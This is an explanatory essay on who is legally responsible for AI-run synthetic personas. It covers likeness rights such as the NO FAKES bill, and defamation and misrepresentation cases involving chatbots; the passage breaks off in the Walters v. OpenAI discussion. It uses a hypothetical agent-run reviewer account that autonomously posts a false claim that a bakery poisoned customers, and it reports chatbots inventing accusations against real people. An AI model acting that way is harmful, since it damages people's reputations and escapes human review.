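# Who is responsible for what a synthetic persona says and does

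## What is a synthetic persona, and what does it take to hold someone responsible for one?

A synthetic persona is a name, face, voice or character that an AI system presents as the speaker or actor. It may copy a real person, as when a cloned voice sings a song the singer never recorded, or it may be invented. Synthetic personas sing, sell cosmetics, answer customers' questions and write reviews, and most of them do no harm. When one defames somebody, cheats a customer or damages property, holding someone responsible requires both attribution, which means identifying the model, account or person that produced the words or the act, and liability, which is the legal duty to answer for the harm. Either can easily be established without the other. Investigators can trace a post to its source and find that the source isn't liable, and a court can be ready to award damages against a defendant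 whom nobody can find.

### Four kinds of persona

An unauthorised digital replica is a realistic computer-made copy of a real person's voice or appearance, published without that person's consent. The best-known early case is the song "Heart on My Sleeve", released in April 2023 with cloned vocals of the musicians Drake and The Weeknd. It drew over fifteen million views on social media. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), neither artist knew of the song before its release.

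A licensed replica and an unauthorised one can be the same file, so whether a replica is authorised depends on its licence and can't be settled by studying the recording. Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill that came out of committee in June 2026, a living adult's licence would be valid only if it is in writing, is signed by that person or a representative, and describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. It could last ten years at most. If an actor licensed a voice replica for audiobooks and someone used it to sell diet pills, it would probably become an unauthorised replica, even though the audio had not changed.

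An invented persona copies no particular real person. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) describes the commercial version, a computer-generated character that posts, gathers followers and endorses brands. *These 5 'influencers' are taking over social media* (Kandangwa, 2026) lists several, including Emily Pellegrini, Shudu Gram and Milla Sofia, in a genre that features front-row seats at Paris Fashion Week and invitations to top restaurants. The NO FAKES bill protects only human beings, living or dead, so it would give nobody a claim over such a character, and any complaint has to come from someone the character has harmed.

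Who runs the invented persona matters a good deal. In some cases a person does, choosing the pictures and approving each caption. In others an agent does: an AI system that takes actions through tools, over several steps, with little human review. Followers see the same feed either way. But where a person approves the captions, at least one human being read the words before they went out, and where an agent posts by itself there may be no such human. (Agents can run replicas of real people too. The person copied then has a complaint about the likeness, on top of any complaint about what the agent did.)

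Suppose an agent runs a social network account for Dora Finch, a restaurant reviewer who does not exist. The agent picks the restaurants, writes the reviews, posts them beside a generated portrait and replies to comments. Then the account posts a false claim that Holm Street Bakery has poisoned its customers. Someone may have told the agent to post it, or the person who set up the account may not know about it until the baker's lawyer contacts them.

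### Who may stand behind one

Six parties can have a hand in a persona, and each controls and records something different.

| Party | What it controls | What records it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trained the model | Training, built-in refusals, any watermark, licence terms | Training and test records; nothing about use once others run their own copy |
| Vendor, which hosts the model | Access to the model, suspension of accounts | For each call, the input, output, time, session and account; billing details |
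| Operator, which sets up and runs the persona | The persona's character, its instructions, tools and passwords | Prompts, the agent's action logs, contracts with clients |
| User, who gives requests to someone else's persona | The requests | A copy of the conversation, perhaps |
| Platform, on which the persona appears | Whether the post and the account stay up | Sign-up details, login addresses, posting times |
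| Person copied, if there is one | Permission to use the voice or face | Signed licences, original recordings |

One company can fill several of these roles. The operator may also be working for a principal, the human or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. For example, Finch's operator could be a marketing agency, and the principal could be the agency's client, a rival bakery.

The entries for vendor and operator follow *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a computer-security paper on tracing agents to their owners. According to the paper, a vendor sees the text that goes into and comes out of the model, but not what the agent then does in the world. People on the receiving end see what the agent does to them, but not the system behind it. The victim of a romance scam, for example, "sees only the persona presented in the conversation". *Who Owns This Agent?*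 calls this split the observability gap. The operator comes closest to seeing both sides, but also has the strongest reason to delete its logs.

### What "responsible" can mean

Moral responsibility is a matter of blame, and it can fall on people who owe nobody any money. Civil responsibility means compensating the injured party or obeying a court's order to stop. Criminal responsibility brings punishment by the state, which normally has to meet a higher standard of proof and, for most serious offences, show a guilty state of mind. Regulatory responsibility means answering to a public authority for breaking rules about how to build, sell or label a system, whether or not anyone was harmed. In *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, Mackey, the chief legal officer of the technology investor SoftBank, points out that the European Union's AI Act is regulatory in this sense, because it aims to prevent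 harm and does not settle who pays afterwards. An operator could be fined for failing to label Finch as artificial without owing the baker anything for that failure.

The baker wants a correction and money, so civil law matters most here. Five of its ideas recur in any argument about agents.

Someone is negligent when they owe a duty of care and carelessly cause harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The fullest recent treatment of how negligence applies to AI is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement, written by practising lawyers and published in July 2026, covers non-deliberate harm and does not bind courts. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a solicitor who belonged to the expert group behind the statement, summarises the taskforce's view. According to this summary, careless users of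 AI are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually will not be liable for uses it could not foresee.

Product liability makes the producer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, without proof of carelessness. How much this helps the baker depends on where the baker lives. In England, strict liability generally covers AI only inside a tangible product such as a robot, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), so a reviewer that is only software falls outside it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, as Mackey notes. For the United States, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agent failures, cites legal scholars who would hold developers liable for defective design, but finds no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents.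 Even where product liability applies, it may not cover the kind of damage a libel causes.

Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, liable for a wrong that another committed, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The wrongdoer must be a person in the eyes of the law. An AI system is not, so the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what the system itself does, though an employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses it. A literature review, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), reports that the legal scholar Lior uses the employer's liability as the basis of an argument for strict liability for AI harms, with developer and deployer both counted as possible principals. This is a proposal to change the law, and the baker could not rely on it in an English court today.

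Actual authority exists when a principal's words or conduct give a legal agent (a person or firm that acts for the principal) good reason to think the principal wants the act done. Apparent authority exists when the principal's conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe the legal agent has permission, even if the principal privately forbade the act. A language model cannot consent to be anyone's legal agent, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, so neither doctrine strictly fits. The same work predicts that courts will probably still treat the system as an organisation's instrument if the organisation configured it, gave it credentials and presented it as acting for the organisation.

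These two ideas would matter more if Finch had ordered two hundred pastries and never paid. Even then, apparent authority would be hard to apply, because it depends on an outsider connecting the act with a principal. The baker would have believed Dora Finch was real, and the operator hiding behind that invented name would have presented no one else to the baker.

### Four links to prove

To get a remedy for the post by tracing the technology, the baker has to connect the output to a model, the model call to an account, the account to a legal person (a human or an organisation that a court can hold to its duties), and the legal person to liability. Any of these links can fail even when the one before it holds. Legal scholars have begun to treat identification as a problem in its own right. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that before anyone can assign blame, the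 first question is "Which AI Did It?" They call the tie between an AI's act and some human principal "thin" identity.

On day one the baker has the text of the post, a portrait, a display name and a time. None of these shows which model wrote the text, or whether a model wrote it at all. Some generated content carries a watermark, a signal that a detector can recognise later, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fairly simple processing can remove or forge such signals. There may also be more than one model to find, since, according to Arbel and colleagues, a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances built on several models. Even if the text bears the unmistakable traits of one well-known open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the operator may be running it on a computer at home. In that case the first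 link, from text to model, holds, but there is no vendor, log or account with which to establish the second.

If the operator did use a hosted model, the vendor probably keeps a record of the call for a while. The baker does not know which vendor that is and could not search its logs anyway. Under the tracing scheme that Chocron and colleagues propose, an authority such as the police or a platform's abuse team makes the request, and the vendor can refuse anyone else. A match in the logs would identify an account, but perhaps not the operator. The operator may have used a stolen access key, or the account may belong to a software firm that resells the model to thousands of customers, in which case the vendor's records would identify only the firm.

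Finch has an account with the social network as well as one with a vendor, so the baker can take a shorter route and try to get a name from the network's sign-up details, without learning which model wrote the post. Chocron and colleagues concede that investigators can already solve individual cases like this from platform records, infrastructure logs, payment trails and court orders. They worry about volume, because each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations. For one bakery with one false post, I expect the platform is the place to start.

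The model and the vendor's log become relevant again if the sign-up details are false, if the operator says an intruder took over the account, or if the baker also wants to sue the developer or vendor. At first, though, the baker can see nothing of the account holder except a fictional profile.

The baker knows most about the last link. *AI liability in defamation Part II* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) explains that a defamation claimant in England must show that the statement refers to them, reached a third party, and has caused or is likely to cause serious harm. The post names the bakery, and a customer forwarded it, but serious harm will take longer to show, perhaps until the baker has a few weeks of takings as evidence. The baker also has no defendant who counts as the publisher.

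On that point the taskforce changed its approach between draft and final statement. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *AI and liability* (2026) that the new test defines a publisher as someone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A party is more likely to meet this test if it reviews the output beforehand, or if it deliberately deploys the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. An agency that runs Finch for advertising money therefore looks at risk of counting as a publisher. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2*, a developer that only licensed its model is least likely to count as one. Conclusive proof that the model wrote every word would not make the developer more likely to qualify.

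The hobbyist falls between these cases, having set Finch going for fun, told the agent to review restaurants, and stopped reading the posts in the spring. Even if the baker has this person's name, address and vendor account and has proved every factual link, it is still arguable whether the hobbyist authorised a sentence they never saw. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the taskforce's statement leaves open how liability works for agents acting autonomously over multi-step tasks, and how to divide responsibility when several AI systems each contribute to the damage. In the US, the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, doubt that existing law covers agents that go rogue.

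## What do likeness rights settle when a persona copies a real person?

A person whose face or voice a persona copies has a legal claim that the baker in the Dora Finch case lacks. In the United States, that claim usually rests on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, picture, voice and sometimes other parts of their identity. Using the identity without permission is the wrong, even if the persona said nothing false, so the person copied can skip much of what the baker has to prove.

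The right of publicity comes from state law, and its details vary by state. A federal appeals court named it in 1953, in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum*, a dispute between two gum companies over pictures of baseball players. Before that, courts had mostly treated such claims as invasions of privacy. This was a poor fit because privacy law protects people who want to be left alone, while a ballplayer who has already sold his picture to one gum company wants the second company to pay. Privacy claims also normally end at death, but many states let heirs inherit the right of publicity.

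Copyright and trademark law leave gaps, as the cloned vocals on "Heart on My Sleeve" show. Copyright protects particular works, such as a song or a recording of it, but not the sound of a person's voice. U.S. copyright law explicitly prevents the owner of a recording from using that copyright to stop a new recording that merely imitates it. Trademark law protects signs that identify where a product comes from. A celebrity can use it against a false endorsement, but has to show that the public is likely to be confused, and a clone with "AI cover" in its title may confuse few people.

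### A sound-alike singer and a robot in a wig

In the mid-1980s the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a Ford commercial. Her manager refused. The agency had permission from the song's copyright owner, so it hired Ula Hedwig, a former backing singer for Midler, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. People who knew Midler thought she was the singer in the commercial.

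In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state's likeness statute didn't help Bette Midler, because it protected a person's actual voice and the voice in the commercial belonged to another singer, Ula Hedwig. But the court held that Midler had a claim under judge-made law, because a seller who deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product takes something that belongs to the singer. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against the advertising agency that made the commercial.

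That rule helps stars more than anyone else. An audiobook narrator whose voice no listener could identify would have trouble showing that it is "widely known", and the rule wouldn't apply to a fan who posts a cloned song for fun, because the fan isn't selling a product.

*White v. Samsung* (1992), from the same court, involved a less literal copy. A Samsung advertisement for video recorders, set in the year 2012, showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a letter board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the real show, sued. The court agreed with Samsung that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under the statute, but let her go to trial on the judge-made right because the wig, gown and set together left little doubt that the advertisement referred to her. She eventually won $403,000. Judge Alex Kozinski,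 dissenting when the full court declined to rehear the case, objected that the decision gave celebrities control over anything that reminds the public of them, and so took material away from everyone who wants to parody or comment on popular culture.

A generated presenter could therefore infringe a Californian's rights through costume, setting and catchphrase, even if its face matches nobody's. Legislators writing rules for AI have mostly required a closer resemblance than *White* did, but dropped the condition that the person be famous.

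### State laws written for cloned voices

Tennessee acted early with its ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), which took effect in July 2024 and added voice to a statute that already protected names and pictures. The act covers both a person's actual voice and a simulation of it, as long as listeners can readily identify the voice and attribute it to a particular individual. California's statute did not cover the imitation of Midler's voice. Under the Tennessee act, liability extends beyond the person who publishes a clone to anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. Record companies with exclusive contracts can sue on their artists' behalf.

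California passed two narrower laws, both in force since January 2025. Under the first, anyone who puts a digital replica of a deceased personality into a film or recording without the estate's consent owes at least $10,000. The second covers contracts with living performers. A studio can't enforce a clause letting it use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer negotiated without a lawyer or union. New York adopted a similar contract rule, effective on the same date.

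New York's oldest likeness law, Sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law, dates from 1903. It forbids using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and the legislature later added voice. Another section, passed in 2020, covers replicas of dead performers. It originally let a producer avoid liability by putting a conspicuous disclaimer on the work. The state amended that section in December 2025 to strengthen the heirs' right of consent.

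### Two voice actors meet their clones

In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, decided in July 2025, a federal judge in New York considered how the old statute applies to a modern voice generator. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, a couple who work as voice actors, had each sold recordings to anonymous buyers on the freelance site Fiverr. Lehrman's buyer paid him $1,200 and said the recordings were for academic research; Sage's paid her $400 and said they were test scripts for radio advertisements. Some years later, the couple heard Lehrman's voice, or something very like it, speaking for a chatbot on a podcast about the Hollywood strikes. They alleged that the buyers had worked for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic narration, and that Lovo was offering clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

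Lovo asked the court to throw the case out before any evidence came in. The result was mixed.

| Claim | Outcome in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law: use of a voice for trade without consent | Survived |
| New York consumer protection law: deceptive practices and false advertising | Survived |
| Breach of contract: use beyond what the buyers had promised | Survived |
| Copyright: Lovo's use of Sage's actual recordings | Survived |
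| Copyright: training the model on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to plead it in more detail |
| Copyright: the new speech that the clones produce | Dismissed |
| Federal trademark law: false association and false advertising | Dismissed |

The trademark claims failed largely because Lovo's customers were buying the voices for how they sounded. They weren't relying on the voices as a sign of who stood behind a product, and few listeners could have named either actor. The claim over the clones' output failed because of the copyright rule on imitations. So the widest protection came from a statute whose authors were thinking of faces on flour packets, and it came without any need for fame. (Surviving a motion to dismiss only means that the actors could go on to try to prove what they alleged.)

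The claimants also had an unusual advantage in knowing whom to sue, because Lovo sold the voices openly under its own name.

### What the NO FAKES Act would change

The NO FAKES Act would add a single federal right to this patchwork. Sixteen senators from both parties introduced it on 20 May 2026, and the Judiciary Committee replaced much of the wording before reporting it to the Senate. The details below come from the committee's version.

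Under the U.S. Senate bill, a digital replica is a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual's voice or visual likeness. It must appear in a recording, image, video or transmission in which that individual never performed, or in an altered version that materially changes the fundamental character of a real performance. Remixing or remastering with the copyright owner's permission doesn't count. Neither of the Californian cases would fit this definition, because Hedwig's voice was human rather than computer-generated and Samsung's robot was not a highly realistic likeness of Vanna White.

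Making a replica would not by itself violate the bill. Liability begins when someone makes it available to the public without authorisation, and knows or wilfully avoids knowing that it is an unauthorised replica. A person or company that isn't an online service can escape liability by removing the replica as soon as feasible after learning of the violation. This offers little protection to a deliberate forger, who knows from the start. It matters more to an operator whose agent chose the face or voice without anyone looking, because that operator could often say truthfully that they didn't know. Courts would have to decide how much output an operator can leave unread before it amounts to wilful avoidance.

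The bill applies a separate test to toolmakers. It covers a product or service that is primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified individuals, has little other commercial use, or is promoted by its seller for that purpose. A general voice cloner falls outside the test, and a safe harbour protects its supplier from liability for what customers make with it, even when a customer clones a famous singer. This is close to Tennessee's approach but protects general tools more explicitly. A business like Lovo's would be a harder case. A service that sells a particular actor's clone under an invented name does produce replicas of one individual, but it is unclear from the text whether that individual is "specifically identified" when customers know the voice only as Kyle Snow.

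The right would be a form of property that people could license but not sell outright while alive, and under the committee's wording their creditors couldn't take it in bankruptcy. The committee's text requires a living adult to sign the licence personally, whereas the bill as introduced let a representative sign. Licences for children would last at most five years, need a court's approval, and end at eighteen. Contracts under a union agreement that deals with replicas would be exempt from these limits. Adults' licences would last at most ten years, but a recording or film made under a valid licence could stay in use, on the licence's terms, after the licence ran out. After death the right would last ten years, and heirs could renew it in five-year steps for up to seventy years if they kept the voice or likeness in public use.

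A platform that hosts uploads becomes liable only after it receives a proper notice or a court order, or wilfully avoids receiving one. The notice must identify the person copied and the location of the material, and state a good-faith belief that no exclusion applies. To stay protected, the platform must then remove the replica as soon as it feasibly can and tell both the sender of the notice and the uploader. Sites built around user uploads must also take down later uploads that match the replica's file fingerprint, an identifier shared by copies of the same file. This stops reposts, but if a forger generates a new clip of the same voice saying something else, the person copied has to send another notice.

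The uploader can answer with a counter-notice, which must include a handwritten signature witnessed in person by a notary, a real address, a sworn statement that the removal was a mistake, and consent to a lawsuit in a U.S. court. The platform may then restore the material after at least fourteen days, unless the person who complained has sued, but it has no duty to do so. Anyone running an anonymous persona must give up their anonymity to get a post back, so many would presumably leave it down. The bill also lets the person copied seek the uploader's identity through a subpoena.

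A successful claimant would receive actual damages plus the defendant's profits, or the fixed sum below if that is greater.

| Who made the replica available | Fixed sum per work |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
| A company or other organisation that is not an online service | $25,000 |
| An online service that tried in good faith to meet its duties | $25,000 |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 for each copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 |

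Courts could add punitive damages for malicious or knowing violations, and a winning claimant would recover legal fees. A label stating that the voice is AI-generated is no defence, unlike under the disclaimer rule that New York first adopted for dead performers. This also differs from French law, under which the offence of spreading generated images or words without a person's consent applies only if the content is neither obviously artificial nor expressly labelled, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026).

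The bill would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films, except claims that state law already recognised on 2 January 2025. That date looks chosen to preserve the ELVIS Act and the Californian laws, which meet the cutoff by one day. New York's December 2025 amendments came too late for this exception, so their survival would be less certain.

None of this is law yet. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*), and it went onto the Senate calendar on 24 June. On 30 September its co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Ted Cruz blocked it. If both chambers haven't passed the bill by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to start again.

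### Takedown and free speech

Cruz had voted for the bill in committee, but Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he objected on the floor that it wasn't ready, because it might cover satire from sites such as The Onion or the AI-generated pictures that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill does not threaten free speech and targets scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Her fellow sponsor Chris Coons said the bill was ready, calling it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" after its hearings, technical review and committee votes.

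The bill's wording gives Blackburn a good deal of support. The U.S. Senate text excludes replicas used in genuine news reports, in commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, and in documentary or biographical works that aren't presented as authentic recordings. None of these exclusions covers sexually explicit replicas. If Trump's pictures are satire, they are lawful under the bill. Someone who sends a takedown notice without considering the exclusions in good faith would owe at least $25,000, which ought to discourage some abuse.

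But the exclusions apply when a court decides who is liable, which happens long after a takedown. Suppose a platform receives a notice about a realistic clip of a senator dancing. The bill imposes no penalty for removing the clip, even if it was obvious parody, but the platform owes at least $25,000 if it keeps the clip and a court later disagrees that it was parody. The bill reduces a platform's exposure to actual damages if it reasonably believed the material wasn't a digital replica, but not if it recognised a replica and reasonably believed it was satire. The second belief is the relevant one for a realistic parody, so leaving it out gives platforms a reason to remove clips before working out whether they are parody.

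The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made a related objection to the 2025 version of the bill. In *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed – and It's So Much Worse*, it argued that a duty to keep matching material down would push platforms into automated filtering, and that filters are bad at recognising lawful uses. File matching is a narrow kind of filter, and the 2026 text disclaims any general duty to monitor. But a matching tool compares only the footage, so it could also flag a news report that includes the fake clip in full, where the footage is lawful even though it was unlawful in the original post.

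Blackburn's argument about scams, which she also made after the committee vote (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026), strongly supports the need for some remedy. A cloned voice asking a grandmother for bail money has no free-speech value worth protecting. But her argument doesn't answer Cruz, whose examples were political. Extending the reduced damages to anyone who reasonably believed an exclusion applied would meet much of his concern without helping scammers.

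### Denmark's version

Denmark has been working on a similar right since a broad political agreement in June 2025. An earlier draft was due to take effect in July 2026 but didn't. Zenia Stampe, the culture minister, introduced a new bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, as B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported. A week later, while the bill was still a proposal, Rønde (2026) recommended it in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* as a starting point for the rest of Europe.

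The bill would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent, whether or not the person is famous. It would also give performers additional protection against imitations of their performances. The earlier draft, which the Danish Ministry of Culture notified to the EU, covered every natural person, including foreigners. It did not extend to Greenland or the Faroe Islands without further steps, although one of Stampe's examples was a Danish politician whose likeness appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland.

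Both the American and the Danish bills depend on the consent of the person copied and use platforms to enforce it, but they differ on satire. Denmark's exception covers caricature, parody and social criticism, but Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) notes that it does not apply when the imitation is misinformation posing serious dangers to others. The American bill has no such condition. Stampe conceded to B.T. that the line would be hard to draw and said the courts would draw it. But her bill also aims for quick removal by platforms, so content moderators will usually be the first to apply the satire exception.

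Denmark has put the new right in its Copyright Act, and critics say it belongs elsewhere. *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (Karttunen, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, sets out the case against using copyright. Copyright protects original works that reflect their author's own creative choices, and a person's face is not such a work. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer, so the victim of a deepfake seldom owns the rights to the pictures used to make it. Personality rights, which in Europe grow out of the right to respect for private life, protect the person depicted and so fit the injury better. Danish officials have largely accepted this point. In their notes to the earlier draft, they said they did not mean to give citizens a new copyright, and they seem to have been codifying unwritten personality rights that Danish law already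 recognised.

The dispute is therefore partly about labels. The IPKat's *Deepfakes*, a guest post on an intellectual-property blog, notes that placing the protection in the Copyright Act doesn't turn it into copyright. In practice, the statute makes enforcement easier. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, someone who reports illegal content to a platform must explain why it is illegal, and they can do so briefly by citing a statute that forbids unauthorised imitations. Relying on an unwritten principle is harder, especially when the moderator works in another country.

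The more serious criticism in Karttunen's briefing is that Denmark may not need the new right. Danish law already punishes identity theft and restricts the commercial use of people's pictures, and some experts would rather focus on enforcing those rules. The right's reach would also be limited, because large platforms would have to block an unlawful imitation only for users in Denmark, and people elsewhere could still watch it.

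### Personas that copy nobody in particular

All these laws require an identifiable person, but a persona can closely imitate someone without meeting that condition, most easily in text. Suppose Dora Finch's operator told the model to write like a well-known newspaper critic, and its posts had the critic's short sentences and contempt for foam. The NO FAKES definition requires a recording, image, video or transmission of a voice or visual likeness, so prose would not qualify, however close the imitation. Copyright doesn't protect style either, and the U.S. Copyright Office's 2024 report on digital replicas advised against including artistic style in a new federal right. The critic would have a better case if Finch's operator used the critic's name to advertise the account, because state publicity laws cover names.

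A generated face raises the opposite difficulty, since it may resemble someone by accident. If Finch's portrait looks exactly like a schoolteacher in Ohio, and her pupils recognise her at once, it may well meet the NO FAKES definition. The committee added a rule that there is no liability for a replica if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the person either has no public recognition or has a likeness without commercial value. The teacher would therefore have no claim under the bill, even after writing to the operator and proving who she was. The rule would not protect the operator against a film star, who has public recognition and a commercially valuable likeness. Even then, the operator would have no liability before learning of the resemblance, and could take the portrait down at that point.

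The bill doesn't define "purely coincidental", and the term is likely to cause trouble. It plainly applies if the image model wasn't trained on the teacher's photographs. But if the model trained on two hundred of them, the likeness has a cause, even though nobody intended it. The developer has the training records that would show which happened, and neither the teacher nor the operator is likely to have them.

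If an operator blends ten actors' faces until no viewer can recognise any of them, none of the ten would have a claim under these laws, because the result isn't readily identifiable as anyone. The same goes for a fully invented performer. When the AI "actress" Tilly Norwood appeared in 2025, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained that her makers had used a program trained on the work of countless performers without permission or pay. Likeness law doesn't cover that complaint unless a particular performer is identifiable in her.

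A New York law in force since June 2026 instead requires whoever produces or creates an advertisement to disclose conspicuously that it contains a synthetic performer, if they actually know that it does. The law defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation meant to give the impression of a human performer but not recognisable as any identifiable natural performer, so it covers personas that likeness rights do not. Audio advertisements are exempt, as are those that use AI only to translate a real performer's words and those for a film or video game that use its own synthetic characters.

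The rule protects viewers from being misled about whether a performer exists, but it doesn't give anyone property rights in a face. It also doesn't require the advertiser to name the persona's operator or the model behind it. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

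## Who is liable for what a persona says?

The baker's complaint about Dora Finch concerns words, so it falls under defamation, the law on false statements that damage a reputation. Courts developed that law for human authors, who choose their words and can check whether they are true. When a model wrote the words, the claimant has to find a person whose conduct or state of mind satisfies each element of the claim.

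### The elements, one by one

Publication means only that the statement reached someone other than the person it describes. A chatbot's answer to one stranger is enough, but an answer that only the claimant saw is not. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court considered what a claimant must allege about publication at the start of a case. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleged that Google's chatbots had invented a criminal record for him and sexual assault accusations against him. He pointed to two people who had asked him about such claims, and to a chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

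Google objected that Starbuck was relying on figures from a chatbot he said made things up. The judge let the allegation stand because Delaware requires only a conceivable case at that stage. The figures are weak evidence, since a chatbot that invents convictions can also invent a user count. But Google may have records of who received which answers, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

The second element, a false statement of fact, depends on how a reasonable reader would take the words, so it doesn't matter that a model has no beliefs. If Finch's account called the bakery's rye bread dull, that would be opinion, but "poisoned its customers" is a statement of fact.

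The statement must also be about the claimant, even if nobody intended it to be. In the English case *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), a newspaper made up a churchwarden called Artemus Jones and described him on holiday with a woman who wasn't his wife. A real barrister named Artemus Jones sued and won, because readers who knew him thought the article meant him. An operator can be liable in the same way if its model invents a villain with a plausible name that belongs to a real person. American claimants would usually have to prove some fault as well.

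Fault is the hardest element of defamation to apply to a model. In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private claimant generally needs to prove only negligence. A public figure suing a company must show actual malice in the particular people responsible for the publication, but there may be nobody who saw the generated text before it went out.

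Claimants therefore look at what people did earlier, when they designed the system, or later, after someone complained. Starbuck does both. He relies on a chatbot's "admission" that Google deliberately engineered it to harm people whose politics its executives dislike. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory. He also says that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 of the statements he is suing over. The letters look like a much stronger argument because they concern what people at Google knew and how they responded, while the admission was generated by the same system that he accuses of making things up.

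English defamation law usually doesn't require proof of fault. Once the claimant has shown that the defendant published a defamatory statement, the defendant must prove that it was true or establish another defence. The argument in England is therefore mostly about who counts as a publisher, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's test applies to that question.

The rules on the last element, damage, vary by place. Delaware lets claimants sue over certain kinds of accusation without proving a specific loss. Tennessee requires actual injury, but emotional distress counts. In England a business that trades for profit must show serious financial loss, so a few weeks of low takings at Holm Street Bakery might not be enough.

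### A business that speaks through its own chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after his grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation, which, unlike defamation, protects the person who relies on a false statement rather than the person it describes. According to the law firm Lerners, he had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made the statement negligently, and that he relied on it and lost money as a result. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found for him on every point in February 2024.

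Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". A chatbot isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. The tribunal treated it as part of Air Canada's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site. Comparing the chatbot to an employee wouldn't have helped Air Canada either, because employers are generally liable for what their employees say in the course of their work, a rule known as vicarious liability.

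According to Business Law Today, the airline also pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another.

Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus a little interest and his fees (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that this was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Courts elsewhere are still likely to reach the same result, because the decision hardly extends existing law. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, called it an incremental step from earlier cases about automated tools. Giving the chatbot a face and a first name would not have changed the outcome, but better testing might have, because Air Canada lost partly for failing to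 take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

### A developer whose model gets the facts wrong

*Walters v. OpenAI* began in 2023, when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he had given it. After further requests, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and never published it.

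A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds, which Loeb & Loeb (2025) and Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* describe.

The court held that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and knew that its training data ended before the lawsuit began.

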